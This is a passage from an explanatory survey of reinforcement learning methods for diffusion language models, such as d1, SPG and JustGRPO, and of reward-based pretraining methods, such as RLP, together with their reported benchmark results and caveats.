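Turok and colleagues showed that a fixed rule for choosing the next blank would leave only one order. But the program would still have to run the network once for every step, while a next-word model needs one run for the whole answer. Raajesh and colleagues explain that the usual rule, keeping the most confident predictions, also provides no gradient that could improve the order, because it makes an all-or-nothing choice.

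In *d1*, Zhao and colleagues use a rough estimate instead of computing the sum. They replace the whole answer with blanks, run the network once and add up the log-probabilities of the original tokens, as if the tokens were independent. As with the two blanks after "I flew to", this makes the nonexistent "New Angeles" as probable as "New York". The estimate also omits the prediction of "York" after "New" has been filled in, which the model uses when it writes one word after the other.

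They also hide a few random tokens of the prompt, choosing different ones at each update. This gives the model varied versions of the same example, so it can learn more from each batch of answers before it has to write new ones.

The method improved accuracy despite the rough estimate. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaDA on 1,000 worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning, training a separate model for each task. With answers of up to 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 32.4% to 38.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. On small Sudoku puzzles, it rose from 6.7% to 16.7%. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers tested several versions from each training run and reported the best.

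### Using a bound in place of the probability

Newer methods often estimate the log-probability of the answer using the negative of the masked diffusion loss, which is a lower bound on it. According to *GDSD* (2026), this takes little compute because averaging over as few as four random sets of blanks can be enough, but the error in the estimate can make training collapse.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) explains one cause of instability. Standard GRPO uses the probability of each token given the ones before it, but the bound holds for an answer as a whole, and its parts are not valid estimates of those probabilities. The paper's method, ESPO, therefore applies the bound only to whole answers.

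Bad answers pose another problem, which Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) address in *SPG*. Raising a lower bound raises the minimum for the probability, but when training lowers the bound, the probability itself can still rise. Suppose the bad answer is the text from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.2 in half of the orders and 0.05 in the other half. Its true probability is 0.125 and its bound is −2.30. If training changes the probabilities in the two halves to 0.22 and 0.04, the bound falls to −2.37, as intended, but the true probability of writing the bad answer rises to 0.13.

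SPG raises the lower bound for good answers and lowers an upper bound for bad ones. The upper bound is hard to estimate from a few samples, so in practice SPG mixes the two bounds for bad answers. Wang and colleagues report that SPG beat earlier methods by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27 on Sudoku. The GSM8K figure may be too high, since Raajesh and colleagues reran the public code and got 83.9% instead of the published 86.1%.

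Raajesh and colleagues avoid computing the answer's total probability by rewarding the whole series of steps that led to it. The log-probability of that series is a sum over steps, just as a next-word model's is a sum over tokens. At each step, the model chooses which blanks to fill and which tokens to put in them. Earlier work counted only the choice of tokens, so the model got no direct feedback about the order of filling blanks. To make the order learnable, Raajesh and colleagues choose the blanks at random, favouring those where the model's predictions are more confident. The method raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1% with answers of up to 512 tokens. The formula is exact, but to save time the researchers merged neighbouring steps and evaluated only some of them.

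Reinforcement learning with a bound also works on much larger models. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on models with up to 100 billion parameters. These models write in blocks, so the chain rule applies between blocks, and the program computes the estimates for all blocks in parallel. The largest model averaged 73.5 on 33 tests, compared with 72.4 for LLaDA2.0. Unlike LLaDA2.0, it can also revise words it has already written, so the improvement may not come from reinforcement learning.

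### Going back to left-to-right order

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach, called JustGRPO. During reinforcement learning, they make LLaDA write from left to right, one token at a time. The chain rule then gives the exact log-probability, and standard GRPO works without changes. After training, the model can again fill blanks in any order.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of JustGRPO and the other methods under the same settings, with answers of up to 256 tokens.

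| Method | Log-probability during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | One pass with the answer hidden | 83.8 | 39.2 |
| ESPO | Lower bound for the whole answer | 84.7 | 40.3 |
| SPG | Lower and upper bounds | 86.9 | 41.8 |
| JustGRPO | Exact, from left to right | 89.1 | 45.1 |

The exact calculation probably explains only part of the lead, because left-to-right writing also produced more varied answers to learn from. Ni and colleagues let LLaDA try each programming problem in HumanEval 1,024 times before any of this training. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right, and 0.6% only when it could choose the order. When it could choose, it put off uncertain words such as "Therefore" and "Since" and wrote easier words first. By the time it filled in the uncertain words, the later text had already determined the argument's direction.

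With only one attempt per problem, choosing the order often worked as well as going left to right, or better. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, it also helped greatly with Sudoku. The advantage of left-to-right order here therefore lies in exploring the many possible lines of reasoning in mathematics and programming.

Training a diffusion model with JustGRPO still takes more computation than training a next-word model. LLaDA has bidirectional attention, so every token needs its own run of the network with all later tokens hidden, which means up to 256 runs for a 256-token answer. A faster version evaluates only the quarter of positions where the model was least certain. Ni and colleagues found that even the full version reached ESPO's best accuracy in about the time ESPO took, and then kept improving.

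The trained model could still generate several tokens at once. On MBPP, another programming test, its lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five tokens per step.

### Reinforcement learning on next-word prediction itself

Reinforcement learning usually needs problems with answers that a program can check. These are scarce, but ordinary text is plentiful, and every next word in it can serve as such an answer. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, where the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if not.

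Researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on mathematical texts, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. The trained model correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens, while the original model, predicting without reasoning, got 20.4% right. Both models then had the same further reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. On a set of 200 problems, the trained model then solved 58.3% and the original solved 52.7%.

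Dong and colleagues also gave the original model ordinary next-word training on the same texts, and its score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. This result is a poor baseline for next-word prediction in general. The texts contained no long reasoning of the kind the model had learned to write, so training on them probably made the model less likely to reason that way.

An all-or-nothing reward is also a crude measure of a prediction. After "we can go over some", both "examples" and "steps" make sense, but only the word in the text earns the reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead measure how much the reasoning helped:

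reward = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p(next token | text so far)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The baseline probability, 0.2 in this example, comes from a slightly older average of the same model. On average, the reward equals how much the reasoning reduces cross-entropy loss, so the model still has to match the text, but it learns to reason before predicting.

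The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column gives the scores after all three versions received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Version | Mathematics | Science | Overall | Overall, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.4 | 34.5 | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More next-word training on the same text | 30.8 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 39.9 |
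| RLP | 31.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP led ordinary training by only about one point in mathematics, and most of its overall lead came from science. Writing out reasoning takes much more computation than predicting a token directly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP stayed ahead even when they gave next-word training 35 times as much text to make up for the difference.

On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the overall average from 42.8 to 61.3. Some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. On the MMLU exam questions, the RLP model's lead over the original shrank from 25 points to 5 after both received the same further training.

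*LoopRPT* (2026) applies a similar method to models that reason without writing words, by passing a text through the same layers several times before predicting a token. The method raised a 2.6-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 81.8 to 85.4 and reduced the average number of passes on a next-word test.

These methods still treat the original text as the correct answer. Tan and colleagues instead use a stronger model to judge what counts as a good continuation. Their model writes several 128-token continuations of the beginning of a document. The stronger model compares these with the original passage and with its own improved version of that passage. Online DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation that uses newly written answers, then trains the model to make the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. Early in training, the best candidate is usually the original or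 improved passage, but later it is more often one of the model's own continuations.

Tan and colleagues applied this to a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Compared with further next-word training, it improved measures of factual accuracy by 36.2% and of safety by 18.5%. Part of the gain may come from knowledge passed on by the stronger model, and any mistakes in that model's judgement also enter the training signal.

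Rewards can also apply to text without a prompt. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) trains a model by adjusting the probability it assigns to an answer without the question, and finds that lowering the probability of incorrect reasoning is especially effective. Training this way before ordinary reinforcement learning gave better results than reinforcement learning alone.

Researchers still dispute the case for rewarding predictions of ordinary text. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) examines methods in which a model reasons about the next stretch of a mathematical text. Many stretches were easy to predict from the words just before them, and the model's reasoning tended to follow a template. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of the same texts and worked examples of long reasoning took much less compute per token. Once a model had learned from that mixture, adding the reward-based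 stage brought no gain, even after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
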